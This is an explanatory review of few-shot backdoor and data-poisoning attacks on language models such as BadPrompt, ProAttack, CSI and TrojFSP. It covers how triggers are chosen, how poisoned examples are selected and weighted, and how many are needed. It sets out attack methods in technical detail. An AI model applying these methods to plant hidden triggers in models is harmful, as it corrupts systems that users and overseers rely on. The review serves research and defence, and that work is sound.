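# Few-shot backdoor attacks on language models: how many samples they need and how far results vary across random seeds

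## What a few-shot backdoor attack is and what is being counted

A backdoor attack trains a machine-learning model to behave normally on ordinary input but misbehave when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker. The signal is called the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is the backdoor. Backdoor attacks on deep learning began in image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary photographs but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a particular sticker. Later researchers applied the attack to language models, where the trigger is a word or phrase.

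In a few-shot backdoor attack, the model learns its task from a very small labelled dataset, often 32 examples. Published answers differ on how many of those examples an attacker must alter and how many must stay clean. They range from two altered examples to several hundred, partly because authors count different things.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", and an attacker wants it to answer "negative" for every review that contains a certain meaningless word. The word is the trigger, and "negative" is the target label. To create a poisoned example, the attacker takes an enthusiastic review from the training data, inserts the word, and changes the label from "positive" to "negative". (Lyu (2025) gives a similar example in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*.) The unaltered reviews are clean examples, and the poisoning rate is the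 poisoned share of the whole training set. A single word is the crudest trigger. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists characters, words, sentences, syntax, meaning and style as triggers, and treats the last three as more natural and harder to notice.

Anyone who reads the training data may notice relabelling, such as a glowing review labelled "negative". A clean-label attack avoids this by inserting the trigger only into reviews that are already negative, so every label stays correct. This is awkward to do in text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a single "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and that many clean-label attacks therefore paraphrase or swap synonyms. The model also learns less about the trigger from a clean-label example, because it can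 fit a negative review from its ordinary wording. It may also learn a looser trigger than the attacker intended. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger is a whole written prompt, but which fragments of the prompt, or similar prompts, could also set off.

### The training objective

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, an attack on models trained with 16 examples per class, write the attacker's problem as a sum of two losses:

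$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x^{(i)},\,y^{(i)})\in D_c} L\big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\,y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x^{(j)},\,y_T)\in D_p} L\big(f(x^{(j)}\oplus\tau;\theta),\,y_T\big)\right]$$

θ stands for all the numbers that training can adjust, and f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x. L is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the label it is compared with. D_c is the set of clean examples, each with its correct label y, and D_p is the set of poisoned examples. τ is the trigger, x ⊕ τ is the input with the trigger inserted, and y_T is the target label. "Arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible. That value is θ*, the parameters of the backdoored model.

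The attack consists of adding the triggered sum to the clean sum that ordinary training would minimise. The same formula covers clean-label poisoning if D_p contains only examples whose true label was already y_T.

A small dataset makes the balance between the sums delicate. Every example carries the same weight, and Cai and colleagues take their poisoned examples from the user's fixed set, so each one replaces a clean example. In a set of 32, two poisoned examples leave 30 clean ones, and ten leave 22. A model can also easily fit the triggered examples by favouring the target label on every input and ignoring the trigger. Only clean examples from other classes count against that solution, and a two-class set with 16 examples per class contains at most 16 of them.

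### Why sixteen examples per class

K-shot training means training with K labelled examples for each class, so the total is K times the number of classes. Papers in this area usually set K to 16, a choice that comes largely from *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020). With GPT-3, a large language model released earlier that year, a handful of worked examples in the input could be enough for a new task. Gao and colleagues wanted something similar from models small enough to tune on ordinary research hardware, and they argued that a few annotations, "e.g., 32 examples", are easy to acquire. They limited the validation set, which is used to choose training settings, to the same size as the training set because a larger one confers a significant advantage. A two-class task therefore uses 32 examples for training and another 32 for validation,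 though papers tend to emphasize only the training examples.

Gao and colleagues' main technique was prompt-based fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning adds a new classification layer to the pretrained model. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, the 355-million-parameter model used in most of these experiments, that layer has 2,048 new parameters, which start at random values and must be learned from 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new parameters. It appends a template such as "It was ___." to a review and trains the model to fill the blank with "great" if the review is positive and "terrible" if it is negative. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks, so it has little left to learn. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, prompt-based fine-tuning reached 92.7% accuracy with 16 examples per class, compared with 81.4% for standard fine-tuning on the same number of examples.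 Standard fine-tuning on the full training set reached 95.0%.

A soft prompt replaces some or all of the template's words with vectors that correspond to no actual words and that training adjusts directly. Many methods freeze the rest of the model and tune only these vectors. Cai and colleagues attack soft prompts but also include the pretrained model's parameters in θ, which gives the attack far more parameters in which to encode a backdoor than the prompt alone provides.

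Sixteen examples per class looks like a convention more than a threshold. *Revisiting Self-Training for Few-Shot Learning of Language Model* (2021) kept the number along with Gao and colleagues' prompts, and Cai and colleagues call 16 training plus 16 validation examples per class a typical few-shot scenario. *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) instead used eight examples per class and no validation set. The effect of using 16 examples also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on SST-2 nearly saturated at 16 per class. On SNLI, a harder task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy kept rising, and prompt-based and standard fine-tuning performed equally well only at about 256 per class.

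### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can reach a few-shot model from three positions, and an example count means something different in each.

The attacker may be the one who trains the model. A user uploads a small labelled dataset to a service, and the service returns a backdoored model. Cai and colleagues assume this arrangement, which Gu and colleagues had already described as outsourced training. The attacker controls all of the training, including the examples, the learning rate and the final weights. But the user supplies only 32 examples, and accepts the model only if it reaches a set accuracy on held-out data that the attacker cannot access. The service could train several times and return the model from the run that worked best.

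The attacker may instead slip examples into a training set that somebody else will use. Fendley and colleagues call this data poisoning and distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies such an attacker, who can alter a fixed number of documents, for instance by editing public web pages or infiltrating the contractors who write fine-tuning data. The victim chooses the settings and runs the training, so the attacker cannot discard a failed attempt. Clean data may be plentiful, and the number to report is how many documents the attacker must plant.

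The attacker can also corrupt a pretrained model before the user downloads it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, continued the pretraining of RoBERTa-large on 30,000 plain sentences so that certain triggers would force a fixed internal response at the blank. Users then tuned the model on their own clean data, mostly with 16 examples per class but with 64 for two harder tasks. The triggers still worked, with an average success rate of 99.5% over six datasets. "16-shot" in that experiment describes the users' data, which the attacker never touched. The attacker used about a thousand times as many samples as there are in a 32-example training set.

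### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers summarise most experiments. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears; for a classifier, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines it as the fraction the model assigns to the target label. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs a high ASR for the attack to be useful and a high CA for the user to accept the model.

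Neither CA nor ASR means much alone. A normal model has high CA and no backdoor, and a broken model can have a high ASR without having learned the trigger. Suppose the attacker's target is "negative" and a model gives that answer to every review in a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. With the trigger inserted into all 200 reviews, its ASR is 100%. Without the trigger, its CA is 50%, and only this figure shows that the model can't tell positive reviews from negative ones.

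Some published results are close to this. Cai and colleagues compared their attack with four older ones, and the two with the highest ASR of all, EP and LWS, had a CA of around 50% on four two-class datasets and 20% on a six-class one. By Gao and colleagues' figures, always answering with the most frequent class scores between 50% and 51% on those two-class datasets and 18.8% on the six-class one. Cai and colleagues also rank attacks by the sum of CA and ASR, and the always-"negative" model would score 150 out of 200 on that scale.

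ASR also depends on which test inputs are counted. Xu and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, and they record a success if any one of several triggers changes the answer. Cai and colleagues also describe a denominator of correctly predicted inputs. Taken literally, that rule gives the always-"negative" model an ASR of zero, because the trigger never changes its answer. But the rule gives 100% to a model that answers "positive" to every untriggered review and "negative" to every triggered one. That model has learned the trigger perfectly without learning the task, and its CA is also 50%. So a CA near chance shows that training went wrong, but not how. A direct check would be to count how often the model gives the target label to untriggered inputs from the other classes.

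Some papers also measure how specific the backdoor is to its exact trigger. Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model still behaves normally when an input contains a similar but wrong trigger. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* uses the false triggered rate, the ASR of a signal other than the true trigger, measured on inputs whose correct label is not the target.

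When a model writes free text, there may be no target label, so the experimenter has to define success. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor switches the output from English to German, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered outputs that switch. In another, the trigger produces gibberish, and they count an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, rises by more than 50.

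### What a seed controls

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in an experiment. In a few-shot experiment, these can include which examples the program draws from the full dataset, the starting values of any new parameters and the order of the training data. Rerunning the experiment with the same seed should repeat these choices if the code, data and computing environment stay the same, while a new seed gives new ones. A split is one draw of training and validation examples.

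Gao and colleagues warn that results on small datasets "may change dramatically given a new split of data", and they report the mean and standard deviation over five splits. Cai and colleagues also average over five sampled training sets, and they reuse the seeds of earlier studies. Reusing seeds makes comparisons between methods fairer because the methods use the same examples, but the average still rests on five draws. Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 main configurations with three seeds.

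An average can also hide differences between runs. A mean ASR of 80% over five runs could come from four runs at 100% and one at 0%, or from five runs at 80%. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the paper gives a threshold and the number of runs that passed it. Each run that passes counts as an installation of the backdoor.

### Four views of the evidence

One view is that a handful of poisoned examples is enough. Cai and colleagues report a high ASR with two poisoned examples out of 32, and *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) tests a clean-label attack with between two and ten. A second view is that backdoors are hard to plant with small training sets without lowering CA. The same experiments by Cai and colleagues support this, since the older attacks they tried lowered CA as they gained ASR. A third view is that the number needed is roughly fixed, often in the hundreds,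 however much clean data there is. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. A fourth view is that few-shot scores depend too heavily on which examples are drawn and on other chance factors to support exact counts.

The disagreement is about three points. The first is whether to count only the poisoned examples or also the clean examples, the validation set and any text the attacker used upstream. The second is how much success varies between runs of the same attack, and so whether three or five seeds can show that two poisoned examples are enough. The third is whether attacks can be compared across papers that differ in the attacker's position, the inputs used to measure ASR and the training splits.

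## The view that a handful of poisoned examples is enough

Most of the evidence that very few poisoned examples are enough comes from two attacks. BadPrompt, Cai and colleagues' attack on soft prompts, poisons as few as two of 32 training examples. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* reports high success with six poisoned examples for its clean-label attack, ProAttack. A later clean-label method, in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, is based on a theory of why some poisoned examples are more effective than others at getting a model to learn the trigger.

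### How BadPrompt saves poisoned examples

When Cai and colleagues tested older attacks, clean accuracy (CA) fell as the attack success rate (ASR) rose. With so little data, an attacker needs a trigger that the model learns from very few examples and that doesn't affect its predictions on ordinary inputs. BadPrompt searches for such triggers in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker trains a clean model on the user's examples and uses it to test candidate triggers, which are short combinations of words from examples that already have the target label. The attacker runs each combination alone through the clean model and keeps those the model most strongly associates with the target label. The attacker then drops any candidate whose internal representation is close to the average for examples from the other classes. Cai and colleagues found that 20 candidates were enough and that changing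 the number made little difference.

Both steps reduce how much the model must learn from the poisoned examples. It must learn to connect a meaningless word with a label from scratch, but it has less to learn if the trigger is a phrase that the clean model already treats as a sign of a negative review. Dropping the candidates that resemble other classes protects CA. If the model treated the trigger like an ordinary positive review, learning to answer "negative" to the trigger would also push positive reviews toward "negative", and the attacker would need clean examples to counteract this.

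The second stage fits a trigger to each poisoned example, because a phrase that works well in one sentence may work badly in another. A small scoring component, trained along with the model, gives each candidate a probability for each example. Choosing a single candidate would stop the training signal from reaching the scoring component, so BadPrompt inserts a weighted blend of the candidates' vectors, with some random noise in the weights. This blending may partly explain why two examples have so much effect. The noise can give the most weight to a different candidate each time training passes over an example, so one example can train the model on several triggers.

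Cai and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed. When they picked candidates at random instead of fitting them to each example, ASR fell by 12 to 18 points on the five datasets. When they kept the candidates that resembled other classes, ASR fell on all five, and CA on a six-class dataset dropped from 85.5% to 68.1%. Using the single best candidate for every example worked almost as well as the full method on three datasets, but lowered ASR by 25 points on another and 13 on the last.

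These figures are for DART, one of the two prompt-tuning methods attacked. At least one entry in the same table looks like a copying error, since random choice on SST-2 has exactly the same CA and ASR for both methods. The table supports the claim that both stages make the attack stronger, but it omits the number of poisoned examples, so it can't be used to work out how many fewer are needed with each stage.

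Cai and colleagues varied the trigger's length from one to six tokens (words or pieces of words). ASR tended to rise with length, while CA stayed about the same. An attacker may be able to make up for having few poisoned examples by using a longer trigger, though a longer trigger is easier for a reader to notice.

### Two poisoned examples out of 32

All of these experiments used RoBERTa-large. P-tuning, the other prompt-tuning method, passes its trainable prompt vectors through a small additional network, which DART does not use. Four of the datasets have two classes: SST-2 and MR contain sentences from film reviews, CR contains customer reviews, and SUBJ contains sentences labelled as subjective or objective. TREC contains questions labelled by type, with six types in total.

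For the two-class datasets, Cai and colleagues poisoned 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of the 32 training examples. For TREC, they poisoned 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 of 96. The paper lists the poisoning rates for both as 6.25%, 12.5%, 18.75%, 18.75% and 18.75%, but the last two should be 25% and 31.25%. The listed rates therefore understate the largest share of the data that was poisoned, which was almost a third rather than less than a fifth.

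The paper reports an attack success rate above 97% on MR, CR and SUBJ with two poisoned examples. Clean accuracy hardly fell as the number of poisoned examples rose to ten. This is the best evidence that a handful is enough, but the claim about attack success covers only three datasets and leaves out SST-2. On TREC, the smallest number of poisoned examples tested was six.

The CR figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's table for the full method, which gives an ASR of 94.6% on CR with DART and 95.9% with P-tuning. The table may use a different number of poisoned examples, but adding more generally raised ASR in these experiments, so a larger number is unlikely to explain a lower score.

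EP and LWS had even higher ASRs, but their CA was near chance, so those models may have given the same answer to every input. BadPrompt's CA rules this out for its own results. On SST-2 with DART, the full method had a CA of 92.0% and an ASR of 97.1%. SST-2's two classes are about the same size, so even if all the model's errors on clean inputs were non-target reviews given the target label, they would make up only about 16% of non-target reviews. The trigger must account for the rest of the 97.1%.

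It's less clear how much of the trigger's effect comes from the poisoned examples. BadPrompt takes its triggers from text with the target label and keeps the ones that most influence a clean model. Some of them may change an unpoisoned model's answers, as adding a harsh phrase to a kind review might. The experiment that varies the number of poisoned examples starts at two, so it has no result at zero to compare with. A user sees the model misbehave either way, but the difference matters when counting how many examples the attack needs. If the triggers already worked on half of the inputs, the two poisoned examples would account only for the effect on the other half.

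How the attacker picks the two examples adds another uncertainty. Cai and colleagues describe picking them at random from the whole training set. Taken literally, about a quarter of such draws from a balanced set of 32 would give two examples that already had the target label. The attacker would then have changed no labels, so the run would in effect be a clean-label attack with two examples. Each score is an average over five sampled training sets, so it could mix runs with and without changed labels.

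BadPrompt's advantage over the older attacks was also smaller on TREC, which has three times as many training examples as the two-class datasets. The sum of its clean accuracy and attack success rate beat the next-best attack's by 17.9% to 29.4% on the two-class datasets but by only 3.4% on TREC. The extra examples may have given the older attacks enough clean data to limit the damage. But TREC also has six classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

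### ProAttack: the prompt as the trigger

ProAttack does not relabel its poisoned examples, and an attack without relabelling usually needs more of them. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) found that fewer than 300 relabelled examples were enough for 100% ASR, while a plain clean-label attack needed close to 3,000. Six correctly labelled examples would be remarkably few by comparison.

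The attack exploits the template that prompt-based training puts around every input. The attacker writes two ordinary-looking templates and puts the first on a few examples from the target class and the second on everything else. The only unusual thing about the data is that the first template always appears with the same label, so the model can use the template as a shortcut for predicting that label. At test time, the attacker puts the first template on any input and expects the model to predict the target label.

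The experiments cover SST-2, MR, TREC, OLID (tweets labelled as offensive or not) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatical or not). Each training set had 16 examples per class, except OLID's, which had 24 because its tweets contain many meaningless strings. The paper tests BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, XLNet-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B.

In the main few-shot results, ASR ranges from 83.5% to 100% across the 20 pairings of model and dataset, with an average of 96.5%. The paper describes this as "nearly 100%", which fits most of the pairings but not all. In 14 of the 20 pairings, the backdoored model had lower clean accuracy than an unpoisoned model that used a template. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, for instance, clean accuracy fell from 87.9% to 74.3%.

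The number of poisoned examples behind those results varies from four to ten, because the paper uses what it calls the optimal number for each pairing. It also reports tests of the attacks on validation data for CoLA, MR and TREC. The number seems to have been chosen to balance ASR against accuracy. With six poisoned examples, RoBERTa-large on TREC reached an ASR of 99.5%, but its CA was only 45%. The main results use the run with eight, in which ASR was 90.8% and CA was 85.8%.

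The appendix and the dose tables are more useful for counting because they show every pairing at each of five doses. The table below summarises them.

| Poisoned examples | Median ASR over 20 pairings | Lowest ASR | Pairings with ASR above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 9.6% | 0 |
| 4 | 71% | 37.7% | 3 |
| 6 | 93% | 34.3% | 10 |
| 8 | 97% | 58.0% | 14 |
| 10 | 99% | 77.3% | 15 |

Two poisoned examples were usually too few for ProAttack. With two, ASR exceeded 90% in only three model-dataset pairings, all with XLNet-large, and CA was below 60% in all three. On SST-2, XLNet-large had a CA of 59.5% and an ASR of 94.7%. By the same reasoning as for BadPrompt, a model with a CA that low could have given up to 81% of the non-target reviews the target label even without the trigger. This ASR is therefore much weaker evidence of a backdoor than BadPrompt's 97.1%.

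The typical result becomes good at six examples, although half of the pairings were still at or below 95%. ASR did not always rise as poisoned examples were added. For RoBERTa-large on OLID, it fell from 43.9% with two examples to 34.3% with six, then rose to 91.2% with ten. For the same model on MR, it was lower with ten examples than with eight. The few-shot tables give no standard deviations, so these dips could as easily be due to chance in the training runs as to the number of poisoned examples.

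Poisoning more examples also unbalances the clean training data. With 16 examples in each of two classes, poisoning ten from the target class leaves six with the ordinary template, compared with 16 in the other class. The model may learn that the ordinary template usually goes with the other label, which would lower its accuracy on normal inputs. On SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 85.8% with two poisoned examples to 64.5% with ten for RoBERTa-large, and from 88.3% to 80.4% for BERT-large. GPT-Neo lost less than a percentage point, so the effect depends on the model.

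### Where the figure of six comes from

In March 2026, Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reported that ProAttack needed "as few as six poisoned samples" in some cases. The figure comes from the 2023 ProAttack paper, which reports that the attack exceeded a 95% attack success rate on GPT-Neo with six poisoned examples on SST-2, OLID, MR and TREC.

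The paper's own table contradicts one of those four. With six poisoned examples, GPT-Neo had an ASR of 63.8% on MR and 97.4% on CoLA. The sentence omits CoLA, so "MR" is probably a mistake for "CoLA". With that correction, six examples were enough for one model on four of the five datasets.

Results for the other models with six samples were mixed. XLNet-large also passed 95% on four datasets, but BERT-large and RoBERTa-large did so only on TREC, and RoBERTa-large had the CA of 45% mentioned above. Help Net Security's "in some cases" is therefore accurate, but six samples is not the usual requirement.

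The 2026 coverage also describes a newer study than the 2023 one, with a fifth language model, a test on summaries of radiology reports and a proposed defence. This study appears to be the 2025 journal article that Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore describes in *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025). But the figure of six was already in print in 2023, so its reappearance in 2026 isn't independent confirmation.

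Six poisoned examples are also a large share of a 32-example training set, at 18.75%. The 2023 paper's experiment on the full SST-2 dataset used a slightly smaller share, about 14.5% (1,000 of 6,920 examples). On TREC, six poisoned examples were only 6.25% of the training set, and three of the four models still exceeded 95%.

### Choosing examples that make the trigger stand out

A model learns little about the trigger from a clean-label example if the ordinary wording already predicts the label. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) therefore poisons the examples that a clean model rates least likely to belong to the target class.

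*Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* builds on the same idea. Its hypothesis is that a backdoor is a shortcut whose effectiveness depends on how easy the trigger is to learn compared with the rest of the example. Its method, Contrastive Shortcut Injection (CSI), aims to make the trigger easier to learn and the rest of the example harder.

CSI chooses which examples to poison by training a clean model and comparing the raw scores it gives each class. For each example, it subtracts the average score of the other classes from the score of the target class, then poisons the examples with the smallest gaps. A plainly negative review might score 6 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", a gap of 5, while an ambiguous one might score 2.1 and 1.9, a gap of 0.2. CSI chooses the trigger by having a language model propose prompts, scoring them by how strongly they push the classifier toward the target label,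 and refining the best ones over several rounds. This trigger search resembles BadPrompt's search for phrases that a clean model already associates with the target.

CSI also tries to fix ProAttack's tendency to respond to the wrong prompts. On SST-2 with BERT, ProAttack's true trigger had an ASR of 99.8%, but three fragments of it and one similar prompt also scored between 77.5% and 99.0%. On a clean model, all five prompts scored about 11% or less. (That last result is the kind of control missing from BadPrompt's dose experiment, and it shows that ProAttack's poisoned examples really did teach the model something.)

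The standard remedy is to put fragments of the trigger into training examples from every class, with correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore partial triggers. This worked, but it made the backdoor much harder to plant. At poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2%, ProAttack's attack success rate fell to about 20%.

With CSI's choice of examples and trigger, ASR on SST-2 was 85% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 74% at 0.5%. The paper doesn't report how many examples these rates represent. If it used the same 6,920 training sentences as ProAttack, 1% would be about 69 examples and 0.5% about 35. The paper's formula applies the percentage only to the target class, which would halve those numbers to roughly 35 and 17. Neither estimate includes the examples that carry trigger fragments, which the attacker also has to alter.

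These low poisoning rates come from full-data training and aren't possible with 32 examples, where 1% is less than one example. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* includes a few-shot test but doesn't give the number of poisoned examples. In that test, the fragments cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.0% to 40.4%. Choosing the examples carefully raised it only to 53.3%, and adding the designed trigger raised it above 90%. With full data, careful choice raised ASR much more, from 30.7% to 77.3%.

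The paper's explanation is that suitable examples are hard to find when data is scarce, which seems right, since there are only 16 target-class examples to choose from. The best support for the contrast idea therefore comes from larger datasets. In the few-shot test, most of the gain came from the trigger, as in BadPrompt, and the results don't establish that fewer than ProAttack's six poisoned examples are enough.

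### Limits on models, tasks and access

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked only one pretrained model and three kinds of classification task. They suggest testing two other pretrained models, GPT-3 and T5, and moving on to dialogue, summarisation and translation. ProAttack's few-shot experiments use models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and CSI's main experiments use BERT-base and a smaller version of it. None of the models tested is close in size to those that companies now deploy.

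The radiology test applied ProAttack to a task other than classification. According to NTU, the backdoored model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time when the trigger was present. NTU's account omits the number of poisoned examples, so the result adds no evidence that a handful is enough.

The training method also affects whether the attack works. Help Net Security reports that ProAttack succeeded much less often when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Other methods that restrict the trainable parameters had similar effects, and success rose again when the researchers allowed LoRA more parameters. Six poisoned examples may therefore be too few to backdoor a model trained this way. Shuai Zhao, the study's first author, cautions that LoRA needs careful tuning for each task and is limited as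 a general defence.

All three attacks also assume that the attacker has a good deal of access. In BadPrompt, the attacker is the service that trains the model. In ProAttack, the attacker chooses the template for each training example, and the special template must also be present at test time. Zhao argues that this is realistic because people often reuse public prompt templates, which an attacker could tamper with. That is plausible for a shared dataset that already includes templates, but less so for a user who writes a new template for 32 private examples.

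*Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* describes the attacker with the least access, one who knows neither the user's dataset nor the model's structure. Its method doesn't fit that description, since it picks examples by training a clean model on the training set. The same paper argues that backdoors in soft prompts, such as BadPrompt's, lose their effect when a user retrains the model. If so, two poisoned examples would be enough only when the user runs the service's model unchanged.

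## The view that small training sets make backdoors hard to plant without damage

BadPrompt and ProAttack both retrain the language model itself, which gives the attacker hundreds of millions of parameters in which to store a backdoor. In *TrojFSP* (2024), first released as *TrojFST* (2023), Zheng, Xue and colleagues gave the attacker far fewer parameters by freezing the model and training only a soft prompt on 16 examples per class. They found that an ordinary backdoor attack in this setting badly damaged accuracy on clean inputs, traced the damage to three causes, and proposed a remedy for each.

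The attacker is again a service that trains on a user's small dataset, but this time it returns only the prompt. The user adds this prompt to an untouched copy of the model, so checking the model for tampering would reveal nothing. The attacker uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite some reviews in a fixed grammatical pattern, which serves as the trigger, then changes their labels.

Most of the detailed results are for RoBERTa-large on SST-2, where a clean prompt reached 78.1% accuracy. The plain attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.1% but a clean accuracy (CA) of 56.5%, close to chance.

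These two figures are weak evidence that the prompt contained a backdoor. By the same reasoning as for BadPrompt and ProAttack, up to 87% of non-target reviews could have received the target label without any trigger, so the trigger could have added as little as seven percentage points. The plain attack may mostly have made the model favour the target label.

### Three causes of the damage

The first cause is class imbalance. Consider a training set with 16 clean reviews in each of two classes. If an attacker adds triggered copies of eight reviews from one class and labels them as the other, the target class has 24 examples and the other has 16. If the poisoned reviews replace the originals, as in BadPrompt, the counts are 24 and 8. The model can lower its training loss by favoring the larger class, and it then mislabels ordinary reviews from the smaller one.

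The second cause is overfitting, which means learning patterns in the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The prompt has 20 trainable tokens, each a vector of 1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large, so training adjusts about 20,000 numbers to fit a few dozen examples. When Zheng and colleagues trained a backdoored prompt of this size, its loss was 50% to 85% higher on test data than on training data. Prompt size alone can't explain the damage, though, because the clean prompt also had 20 tokens and reached 78.1%.

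The third cause concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the others. Ideally, the backdoored part of the prompt would receive no attention on clean inputs and strong attention when the trigger was present. In the plain attack, it received about the same attention in both cases, so it disturbed the model's answers on clean inputs and had too little influence on triggered ones.

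These causes probably reinforce each other. If the model could perfectly separate triggered reviews from clean ones, eight extra triggered examples with the target label wouldn't affect its answers to clean reviews. The imbalance does harm because the model has learned the trigger badly and applies some of what it learned from the poisoned examples to clean reviews.

### Balancing the classes

The remedy for imbalance, Target-Class Shrink, reduces the influence of the target class's clean examples to make room for the poisoned ones. In slightly tidied form, the training loss is:

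$$J=\sum_{i\neq t}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(f(x_i^j),y_i\big)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(f(x_t^j),y_t\big)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq t}\sum_{j=1}^{\alpha m}L\big(f(x_i^j\oplus\tau),y_t\big)$$

The number of classes is n, the number of clean examples in each class is m, and t marks the target class. The jth example of class i is x_i^j, and its correct label is y_i. As before, f is the model's output, L is the loss on one example, and x ⊕ τ is an example with the trigger. The attacker poisons a share α of each non-target class. The factor β, between 0 and 1, scales down the clean examples of the target class, and λ sets the weight of the poisoned examples.

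The first sum covers clean examples from the non-target classes, the second covers clean examples from the target class, and the third covers the poisoned examples. Each non-target class contributes m examples. The target class contributes βm clean examples and λαm(n − 1) poisoned ones, since the attacker takes αm from each of the n − 1 other classes. If λ is 1, the target class has the same weight as each of the others when

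$$\beta m+\alpha m(n-1)=m$$

Dividing by m gives the balance condition:

$$\beta+\alpha(n-1)=1$$

A two-class task such as SST-2 has n = 2, so β + α = 1. Poisoning half of the non-target class therefore means halving the weight of the target class's clean examples. The target class then has the equivalent of eight clean examples plus eight poisoned ones, for a total of 16, the same as the other class.

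With more classes, fewer poisoned examples can come from each. SST-5 sorts film reviews into five grades, so keeping β at 1/2 requires α = 1/8. With 16 examples per class, that means two poisoned examples from each of the four other classes, or eight in total. Zheng and colleagues describe α = β = 1/2 as their default for all experiments, but on SST-5 those values would give the target class two and a half times the weight of any other. Either α was smaller on SST-5 or the classes were not balanced there.

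An attacker could also try to fix the imbalance by giving the poisoned examples less weight, but this makes the trigger too weak. With the weight λ at 0.1, the attack success rate on SST-2 was only 35.4%.

Target-Class Shrink raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 68.3%, the largest gain of the three remedies, but lowered the attack success rate from 94.1% to 81.4%. This drop would be expected if part of the original success rate came from a general bias toward the target label, because balancing the classes removes some of that bias.

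### Limiting the backdoor to one token

To reduce overfitting, the attacker trains the backdoor into only one of the prompt's 20 tokens, which cuts the backdoor's trainable parameters from 20,000 to about 1,000. Adding this step to Target-Class Shrink raised clean accuracy from 68.3% to 75.1% and attack success rate from 81.4% to 93.5%.

A separate test varied the number of poisoned tokens in the finished attack. Clean accuracy was 77.5% with one token, 75.2% with eight, 69.9% with 12 and 64.2% with all 20, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The extra tokens therefore gave the attacker no benefit and made the damage easier to notice.

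This seems to conflict with the LoRA results for ProAttack, in which ASR fell when the attacker could train fewer parameters. But restricting the prompt mainly protected CA, which is a different measure. The attacks also differ in their triggers and in whether they change labels, so the two results don't establish an ideal number of trainable parameters for backdoors in general.

### Directing attention to the poisoned token

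The last remedy adds a term to the training loss that rewards the model for attending to the poisoned token when the trigger is present and penalises it for doing so on clean inputs. With this term, CA rose from 75.1% to 77.5% and ASR from 93.5% to 99.3%. Halving or doubling the term's usual weight made little difference, with CA still about 77% and ASR at least 96%.

The finished attack was only 0.6 points less accurate than the clean prompt, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. But Zheng and colleagues added the remedies in a single order, so the size of each gain may depend on which remedies came before it. The attention term, for example, may protect CA only when the backdoor is limited to a few tokens. With all 20 tokens poisoned and the other two remedies presumably still in place, CA was 64.2%, lower than the 68.3% from Target-Class Shrink alone.

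### How many poisoned examples the attack used

Zheng and colleagues also varied the poisoned share α on SST-2, adjusting β each time to keep the classes balanced. The table gives both as numbers of examples. A clean prompt scored 78.1% throughout.

| Poisoned share α | Clean target-class weight β | Poisoned examples | Equivalent clean target-class examples | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 4 | 12 | 77.8% | 84.9% |
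| 3/8 | 5/8 | 6 | 10 | 77.6% | 90.3% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 | 8 | 77.5% | 99.3% |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 12 | 4 | 74.4% | 97.9% |
| 7/8 | 1/8 | 14 | 2 | 71.6% | 97.1% |

With the remedies in place, doubling the number of poisoned examples from four to eight raised ASR by 14.4 points and lowered CA by only 0.3, so there is almost no trade-off between success and damage in this range. The trade-off returns when the attacker uses more poisoned examples. With 14, the clean examples of the target class have the weight of only two, which gives the model little guidance on what an ordinary review of that class looks like.

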